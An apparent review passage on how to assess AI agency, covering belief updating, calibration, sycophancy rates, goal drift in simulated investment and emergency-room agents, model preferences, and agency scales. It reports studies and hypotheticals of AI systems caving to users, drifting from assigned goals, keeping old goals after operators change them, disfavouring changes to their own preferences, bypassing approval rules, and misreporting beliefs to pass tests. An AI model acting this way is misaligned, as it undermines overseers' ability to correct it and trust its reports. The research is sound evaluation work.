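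*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. The theorem is harder to apply to real events, where nobody knows exactly how likely each piece of evidence was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that revises a probability after each search. In one version, a language model estimates how likely the search results would be under each outcome, and the agent uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the new probability from those estimates. An assessor could not use the result as an exact standard, because its accuracy depends on the estimates.

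With factual questions, the assessor can still check whether evidence improves a system's answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected wrong answers that models had repeated when asked again, then showed the models a retrieved sentence. Sentences containing the correct answer fixed 67–76% of these errors. Sentences without it fixed at most 12% by the study's main scoring method, but they overturned as many as 70% of one group of correct answers. A model that drops a correct answer after reading such a sentence is revising its answers too easily.

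### Knowing how sure to be

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

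For forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with outcomes 1, 0 and 1, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16, and their average is 0.27. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, so these forecasts do slightly worse, mostly because the second gave a probability of 0.8 to something that did not happen. A real test needs far more than three forecasts.

The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A system that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, even though both are perfectly calibrated. An assessor can measure calibration separately by calculating the expected calibration error. This involves grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by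 group size. Both systems have an expected calibration error of zero.

The assessor also has to choose which signal to treat as confidence. Tran compared four in the same conversations:

- the confidence that the model stated
- the probability it assigned to the words of its answer
- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true
- the output of a probe that Tran had trained to predict correct answers

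After one more user message, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell when measured from stated confidence, rose when measured from word probability, and stayed about the same when measured from the true-or-false judgment. Two assessors using different signals could therefore report opposite changes in calibration for the same conversation. The model's stated confidence also tended to fall as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy did not.

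A system can also express doubt by declining to answer. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B that option, it declined on 94% of the questions it had repeatedly got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had repeatedly got right. An assessor who looked only at the questions it got wrong would overestimate how well it distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't.

### Keeping a well-supported belief under pressure

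Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user even when the user is wrong. An assessor testing for it first needs questions the system can reliably answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options, so the correct answers are less likely to be lucky guesses.

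The assessor should then challenge both right and wrong answers, because a system that never changes its mind would pass a test that counted only how often it abandoned right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) calls the share of right answers that become wrong the cave rate, and the share of wrong answers that become right the correction rate.

Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions with four options and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could then write a reply, up to a maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words), before Lee recorded its final choice. The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

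| Model | Reply limit, tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When given room to reason, the Qwen models corrected over 40% of their errors. Random switching can't explain this, since a model that replaced every wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would correct only a third. OLMo's gains were too small to be certain that it had improved.

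The change in accuracy is a poor measure of epistemic agency because it depends on how much the model knew at the start. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *k* the cave rate and *c* the correction rate, the change is

$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

Challenges therefore improve accuracy only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. A model with the same cave and correction rates but an initial accuracy of 90% would lose accuracy because it had more correct answers to lose. An assessor should report the two rates separately.

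Low confidence doesn't fully explain caving. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

Tran's results were less favourable than Lee's. Models answered factual questions in a few words, without listed options, and a challenge that offered no alternative answer rarely corrected an error. The shorter answers and lack of options may explain the difference. When the user supplied the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to it for 75–95% of its persistent errors, depending on the wording, but plausible wrong answers from the user also replaced many correct ones. After the model switched to a user's wrong answer, the probability it assigned to the answer it now gave being true was 0.85 lower on average, which suggests that it often repeated the user's answer without accepting it as true.

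Models are more easily misled by a wrong suggestion when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises accompanied by misleading suggestions. Average performance fell by 34% when the suggestion was a wrong solution that another model had produced, compared with 11% and 7% when the mistake was presented in two other ways. Models' resistance to the suggestions was only weakly related to their performance without them, and some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable.

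Instructions to resist pressure have mixed effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that such an instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points when the user had stated a false belief. Lee told the much smaller Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect when replies were short.

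Assessors should score what the system finally concludes, because its manner can mislead them. OLMo opened 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers. A second score could record whether a reader would understand the system's correction of a false claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that people sometimes read such corrections as neutral or even as agreement, because the model mixed them with hedging and affirmation.

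The assessor could have a simulated engineer propose corrections to the coding agent's diagnosis of a fault. Half the corrections would be right and half wrong, all worded with equal confidence and supported by arguments of similar length. An agent that accepts 80% of the right corrections and 10% of the wrong ones is weighing the arguments, while one that accepts 80% of both is deferring to the engineer.

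### Whether stated beliefs guide action

All these tests rely heavily on what a system says, and a stated probability may have little to do with what it does. An assessor can compare the two by asking for a probability in one conversation and offering a bet in another, so that the system cannot simply make its choice match its earlier words. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise. A system that wants to maximise its expected points should accept when its probability exceeds

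$$\frac{1}{r+1}$$

With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%. If the coding agent reports a 40% chance that an update will fail but repeatedly refuses the bet, its statement and choice conflict. Testing a single threshold can mislead, however, because the refusal may reflect risk aversion. The assessor should vary both the odds and the evidence.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether a system's stated beliefs match its decisions, without needing to know what the system wants. To pass, a stated belief must contain all the information about the outcome that the system uses in its decisions, and the decisions must shift consistently as the stated probability rises. A model fails if it gives two patients the same probability of heart disease but more often diagnoses the one who has it, because its decisions then use information that its stated probability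 leaves out.

One study tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice contained some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability lacked, though usually a modest amount. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced errors in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the others. Choices shifted clearly in the expected direction in nine combinations, and the results were inconclusive in six. In the remaining one, the fever task, Llama failed outright.

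Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain many different responses. They tested nine models on three tasks: kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and they used 16 prompts for each case, including requests for a probability, bets and decisions with stated penalties for different errors. They then estimated the hidden number from some responses and used it to predict the rest.

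For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less predictable and often chose differently when the same decision was framed as a bet. Of the three models tested for this effect, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to following the instructed thresholds regardless of framing.

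A model's belief can also vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An assessor should therefore repeat the test and record whether a statement and a choice came after the same piece of reasoning.

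Even consistent answers do not prove sincerity. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated system could pass their test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, could make this easier.

### Whether these systems have beliefs at all

Some philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that language models have beliefs. On this view, a model processes information and produces text, and an answer such as "70%" is just more text. Similarly, a thermometer doesn't believe that it is cold, even though its reading changes with the evidence and can guide a decision.

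Functionalists reply that a state counts as a belief if it plays the role of one, changing with evidence and guiding many kinds of action. Smolin and Wilder cite a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. A thermometer plays very little of this role because it responds to only one quantity, in one way. The strongest AI models that Smolin and Wilder tested did far more, and the beliefs estimated for them predicted their choices even in subjects and types of decision that weren't used to fit the statistical model.

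Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They would then disagree about what a belief is, and further behavioural tests are unlikely to settle that. This disagreement matters for questions such as whether a false statement was a lie, since lying requires believing otherwise, but it matters much less for predicting what the coding agent will do.

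Some systems may have no belief about a particular claim, even in the functional sense. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that a model's apparent beliefs may arise from several internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Tran argues that signals cannot all measure one underlying confidence if they respond to different things and give conflicting readings of the same conversation. If the coding agent's answers about an outage change with the wording and do not predict its choices, the assessor should record that the tests found no stable belief about the cause, because a low score for updating would wrongly imply that the agent had a belief to update.

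## Assessing normative agency: how the system handles goals and rules

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to leave the payment software alone. If the agent works out that the rule also covers a shared file on which payments depend, it shows normative competence, the ability to understand and apply the goals and rules a system has been given. If it refuses a colleague's request for an exception, or ignores the rule because it considers the rule pointless, it shows normative independence, which is how far a system keeps, ranks or rejects goals and rules regardless of what other people want.

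Competence and independence in handling rules need separate scores because high scores mean different things. High competence is usually reassuring, since a competent agent is less likely to break a rule by misreading it. High independence can be worrying because the people responsible for the agent may be unable to change what it does. Low independence is also risky because anyone who can message the agent may be able to talk it out of a security rule. Averaging the two could give the same score to an agent that understands every rule but lets anyone talk it out of them and to one that misreads its rules and resists correction.

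### Competence with rules that conflict

The normative alignment levels in Wissuchek and Zschech's typology offer a starting point for measuring competence. Suppose the coding agent has two rules: publish nothing without an engineer's approval, and never leave customers' personal data exposed. At three in the morning, it discovers that an update has made customers' home addresses visible on the website. It has a fix ready, but no engineer answers. The last column of the table applies each level to this case.

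| Level | What the system can do | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, unaware | Pursues its task without considering norms | Carries on with its assigned work and leaves the addresses visible |
| 1, rule-bound | Follows explicit rules without understanding the reasons for them, and cannot handle new conflicts | Stops, or applies whichever rule comes first in its instructions |
| 2, norm-aware | Applies social and ethical norms in context | Recognises an emergency, tries every other contact it has, and keeps the fix ready |
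| 3, value-aligned | Reasons about moral trade-offs in new or conflicting situations | Hides the affected page, which an engineer can easily undo, leaves the rest of the fix for approval, and reports what it did |

The level 3 agent has broken the approval rule, so the top of this competence scale includes some independence. Its employer might be grateful, or might conclude that the agent will publish without approval whenever it thinks it has a good enough reason. An assessor can separate competence from independence by first scoring the agent's analysis, based on whether it noticed both rules, understood what they protect and found the least drastic option. The assessor can then record whether it acted without approval in the independence result, because another agent could produce an equally good analysis and still wait for an engineer.

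Wissuchek and Zschech rated four products on this scale in February 2025. They placed OpenAI's Deep Research and Operator and Microsoft's Copilot Agents at level 2, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat at level 1. They based these ratings mostly on safeguards that the developers had built in. Copilot Agents, for example, follow a company's settings for keeping data and labelling sensitive files. A system can obey such settings without understanding them, and the typology defines that as level 1.

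A better test uses an action that a rule permits but that defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose the company bans updates on Friday afternoons because nobody works at weekends to repair a fault. The assessor asks the agent to publish an update on a Thursday afternoon before a public holiday, when the office will be empty for three days. A rule-bound agent publishes it, since it isn't Friday. A norm-aware agent points out that the reason for the ban still applies and asks whether to wait. The assessor should also test the agent on an ordinary Thursday, to check whether it asks before every update.

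### Rigidity, independent operation and persistence

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes three dimensions of agency that it considers distinct from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, whatever each task requires. A coding agent that insists on the same style of testing for a throwaway script and for banking software has rigid preferences. Independent operation is how far a system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing the same goal with new strategies when its first approach fails.

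Independent operation is closer to autonomy than to normative agency, because an agent that never asks questions may still abandon its goal as soon as someone objects. The assessor should record independent operation with the approval arrangements and base the independence result on the other two dimensions.

Goal persistence, as Boddy and Joseph define it, includes overcoming both technical obstacles and people's decisions. An agent might try a second approach after a program crashes, which its employer wants, or try a second route to publication after an engineer refuses approval. A single persistence score would reward both, so the assessor should record what stood in the agent's way and whether anyone with authority had put it there.

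### Measuring them from inside the model

Boddy and Joseph propose to read all three dimensions from a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. They would use linear probes, which calculate a score as a weighted sum of the model's internal values, and apply them to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. The same technique would let people adjust the dimensions through what Boddy and Joseph call "agency sliders". The procedure would run as follows:

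1. **Write scenarios.** Each has several steps and concerns one dimension. For goal persistence, some might show an agent that keeps trying after a failure and others an agent that gives up.
2. **Train a reader probe.** The model processes the scenarios, and the probe learns to score the dimension from the activity they produce.
3. **Train a control probe.** This probe supplies a direction in which to shift the activity. Developers would apply it at the layers where a shift has the largest effect on separate test tasks.
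4. **Set a target.** The user picks a value between −1 and 1 for the dimension.
5. **Shift the activity.** The software adds a multiple of the control direction and adjusts it until the reader probe's score reaches the target.
6. **Calibrate the units.** A shift of size 1 moves the reader probe's output by one standard deviation, its typical spread over a fixed set of examples.

If *h* is the activity at layer *ℓ*, *v* the direction for dimension *d*, and *α* the size of the shift, step 5 is

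$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha_d\,v_{d,\ell}$$

The evidence for the technique comes from a different use. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a chatbot's internal representations of its user, including the user's age, gender, education and social status, and showed that shifting these representations changed how the chatbot responded. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments on agency. They hypothesize that rigidity, independence and persistence have similar linear representations, and say the approach still needs empirical validation.

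Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive system would find it harder to manipulate internal readings than its outputs. This is plausible, but someone must first label the training scenarios as high or low in persistence, and people can check those labels only against behaviour. Unlike a user's age, the right label for an agent that retries after a refusal is open to dispute, because it depends on how one distinguishes obstacles from decisions. The units are also less universal than Boddy and Joseph suggest. One standard deviation may be a much smaller change in a model whose persistence hardly varies than in one whose persistence varies widely, so a slider setting of 0.5 need not mean the same thing in both. For now, an assessor has to rely mainly on behaviour.

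### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any other message) set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. With the stocks available, the models had to choose between low emissions and high profits.

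In one setting, emails and news articles, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns, put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal without ordering it to switch. In a second setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and to return to its main goal once the fund reached a certain size. This tests whether a system starts to treat a means as a goal in itself. A third setting combined the two.

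The main drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, *φ*, with the share in a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{baseline}}-\varphi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which occurs when an agent fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

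Arike and colleagues tested four models, running each condition 20 times with different randomisation. When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding an instruction to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other one nearly eliminated this drift.

That instruction was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Even after 64 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested new money correctly in every run and showed only slight drift through inaction. For all the models, drift through inaction tended to be larger than drift through action.

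Arike and colleagues then looked for causes of the drift. Filling the agent's history with a single repeated token produced little drift, so the length of the history was not the main explanation. Replacing the agent's past messages with random text produced more drift, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this second finding were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

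A high drift score does not show why an agent changed course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted most when given the plain system prompt and profit as the goal, scoring above 0.9. They may have been easily led, or they may have concluded that a fund manager should listen to people complaining about polluted groundwater, which would be a sign of competence. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

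### When an agent should give up its goal

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The paper's drift score measures where the agent's money is at each moment, so it can return to zero if the agent recovers, and its values are not directly comparable with those of Arike and colleagues.

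Menon and colleagues then made the test harder in three ways. First, they had a model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Second, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Third, they gave the model contradictory goals from the start, one in the system prompt and one in a user message. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they act.

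| Model | Taking over a drifting run | System prompt changes the goal | System prompt and user conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Usually keeps the old goal | Often follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |
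| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually identifies the goal but struggles to pursue it | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt more often than the standard version |

Qwen's results look contradictory if independence is a single trait. It gave up its assigned goal when another model's record pointed toward a different one, which suggests weak persistence, but it kept its old goal after the system prompt changed, which suggests strong persistence. Both results would make sense if Qwen tended to continue whatever pattern it found in its history, in which case it did not keep the old goal out of commitment. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept their old goal had missed the change or chosen to ignore it.

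The second test also shows that a low drift score can be undesirable, because an agent that keeps pursuing its old goal after its operators have legitimately given it a new one is hard to correct. Researchers call the willingness to accept such correction corrigibility, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents more resistant to drift may be less corrigible.

In the second environment, a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. The administration sent messages pressing the agent to prioritise by medical need instead. Most of the newer models resisted and got low drift scores, which are good results on this test, but many people would think it better to give way. To judge competence, an assessor must therefore evaluate the goal as well as how firmly the agent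 kept to it.

An assessor could tell the coding agent not to edit the payment software, then vary who asks it to break that rule. In 50 runs, a simulated colleague with no authority over the rule asks for an exception. In another 50, the manager who made the rule uses the same words to withdraw it. An agent that keeps the rule in 46 of the first 50 runs but only 3 of the second 50 is responding to authority. An agent that keeps it in 46 runs of each set is rigid, and one that drops it in 46 runs of each set gives in regardless of who asks.

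### Whether a system's preferences are consistent

Drift experiments test assigned goals. A system may also have preferences that nobody meant to give it, and these could influence which rules it keeps. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models by repeatedly asking them which of two possible events they would prefer. The events came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

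They then fitted a utility to each event, a number representing how much the model values it. In their statistical model, each event *x* has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in utility into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is one point higher than *y*'s and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

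Larger models fitted this pattern better and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. Some preferences were troubling, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers also trained probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. This method is similar to Boddy and Joseph's proposal and has been tested, but it measures which outcomes a model prefers, not how rigidly it holds to those preferences.

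An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes closer to testing for rigidity. They added descriptions of futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to rate these futures lower the more their preferences would change. This suggests that larger models are less willing to accept correction, although the researchers point out that it does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

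A model that chooses consistently among a fixed list of options may not do so in new cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with "ladders", each made up of seven versions of an event, ordered from worst to best. For example, a ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. A model that prefers the middle treatment to a new public library should also prefer the cure to the library. The paper compared 100 ladders with 30 other events and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder event never fell as the event improved.

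| Model | Share of comparisons with no reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning turned on did better than either larger model without it, and Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. These results count against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale.

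The test is strict, because a dip from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that always chose the first option would score 50% at every step and never show a reversal. The share should therefore be read alongside measures of whether preference rises along the ladder, which Ajavi and colleagues also calculated. The test is also limited because AI models wrote the ladders and helped to check them, so a model whose preferences differed from the ladders' order would look inconsistent.

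The two studies are compatible. Three events drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a great deal in value, so a model can rank them consistently. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ much less, which makes reversals more likely.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether the results of surveys measuring language models' cultural values reflect the models or the design of the surveys. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks. An assessor should at least reword the questions and reorder the options before attributing a preference to a system.

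### Whether preferences affect behaviour

A consistent preference matters less if it affects only answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some wider effect. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in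 the other. AI judges compared the results without knowing which version had produced them.

Work done for the preferred outcome did no better than chance, winning 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in effort. Models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised no outcome.

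This is good evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues in everything it does. It leaves open whether preferences affect other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and some of their refusals. For the coding agent, the assessor would test whether a stated preference for one programming language changes which tool it picks when the instructions require another. The assessor can then report separately how consistent the agent's choices are and whether its preferences influence its behaviour.

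### Whether any of this is self-governance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place autonomy on a spectrum from a machine that follows a complex algorithm without real-time human input to a mature person who directs their own life. Full autonomy requires both authenticity and competency. Authenticity requires that an agent's values be its own and not the product of manipulation or oppression. Competency requires skills and attitudes such as critical reflection and self-respect. On this account, an AI system would not govern itself merely because it held stubbornly to its goals.

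From these they derive three requirements:

- **Setting one's own goals.** On one influential theory, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, this involves wanting to have the desires one acts on.
- **Genuine choice between worthwhile options.** They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can decide only whether to drink his last drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but he does not direct his life.
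- **Reflection on one's own values.** The agent must be able to examine its guiding principles and revise them.

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems meet none of these requirements, since their objectives come from programming and training. They compare the systems to people raised under severe oppression, who have absorbed values they cannot question. They argue that although everyone gets their first values from somewhere else, people can examine and revise what they were taught, while current systems cannot.

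Part of that claim can be tested. Mazeika and colleagues' question about futures with reversed preferences resembles Frankfurt's condition because it concerns preferences about preferences. The larger models had such preferences in the sense that their answers formed a pattern. But the evidence from Ajavi and colleagues and from Zhou and Ackerman makes it doubtful that such answers reflect deeply held values. A changed answer would not prove reflection either, since a sycophantic model will change its stated values for anyone who objects. An assessor would need to show that the system revises a value when given good reasons and keeps it when given bad ones. Even that would not establish self-respect, because there is no behavioural test for it.

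In the theoretical account *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classifies an agent as delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if no one does, even if all its goals came from outside. A mandate is an authorisation that defines what the agent may do on the holder's behalf, and the holder can revoke it. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is therefore autonomous, while a coding agent working for a developer is delegated, however capable it is. Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership, which is the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. A software vendor might own an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer.

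The accounts would lead to different records for the same system.

| Question | Formosa and colleagues | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|
| What should the assessor record? | Where the system's goals and values came from, what options it has, and whether it can reflect on its values and revise them | Who holds the mandate, what it permits, how they can revoke it, and who can shut the system down |
| How would the coding agent be classified? | Near the machine end of the spectrum, because its goals come from users and training | Delegated, because the company can withdraw its authority |
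| What about the companion chatbot's refusal to discuss a subject? | Not self-governance unless the chatbot can examine and endorse the preference | Compatible with delegation if the user or company can still revoke the mandate |
| What would change the result? | A demonstrated ability to revise its own values | The end of the mandate, with no change to the software |

Neither Formosa and colleagues' conditions nor Ferreira's classification can replace tests of normative independence. The conditions are so demanding that a system could routinely defy its operators and still count as lacking autonomy. The classification depends on an arrangement between people and the system, so an agent that ignored its instructions would still count as delegated as long as someone held a mandate over it.

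Ferreira's questions are still more useful for safety, because an assessor can answer them from documents and then check whether the answers hold in practice. In a sandbox, the assessor can withdraw the coding agent's authority halfway through an update and record whether it stops, finishes the update anyway, or looks for another way to publish.

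## Assessing generative agency: what the system starts on its own

To assess generative agency, an assessor looks at what the system originated, which may be subgoals within an assigned task, activity that nobody requested, or new tools, copies and successor systems. Producing text, images or code on request, as systems called "generative AI" do, is not evidence of generative agency. If someone asks the coding agent for a poem about databases, the goal of writing it came from the user, even though the poem is new.

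Wissuchek and Zschech illustrate subgoals with a system that manages a meeting by breaking the job into steps such as scheduling the participants, setting an agenda, transcribing the discussion and following up afterwards. Anyone who asked for help with a meeting would expect most of these steps. If the system also planned to merge two departments because of their repeated arguments, only that plan would count as generative, because nobody would expect it. For less obvious cases, the assessor can ask five people who know the job, but haven't seen what the system did, to list the steps they would expect. A step that appears on nobody's list is a candidate for generative agency. If it appears on one or two lists, the assignment was probably vague.

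A system may act without a prompt and still be doing something its user requested earlier. GitHub Copilot, another of Wissuchek and Zschech's examples, monitors a programmer's work and adapts its code suggestions as the work changes. The programmer doesn't ask for each suggestion but installed Copilot to get them. A companion chatbot that writes every morning may only be running a "daily check-in" that its user switched on months ago. An assessor therefore has to look for requests in the settings and standing instructions as well as in the conversation.

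Tools, copies and successors that a system creates need a separate record because they can keep having effects after the system is switched off. People can also request them, and most of the available evidence about them comes from assigned work.

### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a six-level scale for measuring how far a system directs its own behaviour. Presgraves, an independent researcher, designed it to cover what capability tests leave out.

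| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, dormant | Nothing without direct input | A calculator |
| 1, responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers | A chatbot that answers when messaged |
| 2, conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules | A program that sends an email every Monday |
| 3, contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within set limits | An assistant that judges when its user is free to be interrupted |
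| 4, self-directed | Acts from its internal state and sets its own subgoals | A system that starts fixing a problem its user hasn't noticed |
| 5, sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals and operating parameters | A system that chooses its own life goals |

The boundary between the bottom two levels is unclear, because a chatbot that waits for messages is as inactive as a calculator between uses.

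A rater applies the levels to seven dimensions, each with three parts. The last column of this table paraphrases what a system must do to reach level 4.

| Dimension | Parts | Requirement for level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | Background processing, spontaneous ideas, managing attention | Produces unprompted output from its internal state |
| Temporal persistence | Memory across sessions, consolidation of memories, continuity of identity | Keeps a developing identity from one session to the next |
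| Environmental agency | Awareness of activity, adaptation to context, use of tools | Monitors its surroundings and acts on them without a task |
| Social agency | Reaching out, modelling emotions, keeping boundaries | Starts contact unprompted and enforces boundaries |
| Creative agency | Self-directed creation, consistent themes, publishing | Conceives, makes and publishes original work by itself |
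| Self-awareness | Modelling its abilities, reflecting on its states, defending its identity | Defends a coherent identity and reflects on its own thinking |
| Goal formation | Dividing up tasks, giving itself objectives, long-term planning | Pursues long-term objectives of its own |

The scale covers more than generative agency. Keeping boundaries, for example, belongs under normative agency. The most relevant dimensions for generative agency are cognitive autonomy, creative agency, goal formation and the part of social agency that concerns starting contact.

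Presgraves intends raters to score systems from observable behaviour, without access to their software. Some of the tests make this difficult. Level 2 of temporal persistence, for instance, requires a system to retrieve old data through deterministic database queries, but a user who sees a chatbot recall a birthday cannot tell how it found the date.

Each dimension gets two scores. The "Active" score covers periods when the system is working on a task or conversation that a user started, and the "Ambient" score covers idle periods. The first version of the scale had only one score, which obscured a common pattern in which a coding agent makes many decisions for itself during a task, then does nothing until the next one.

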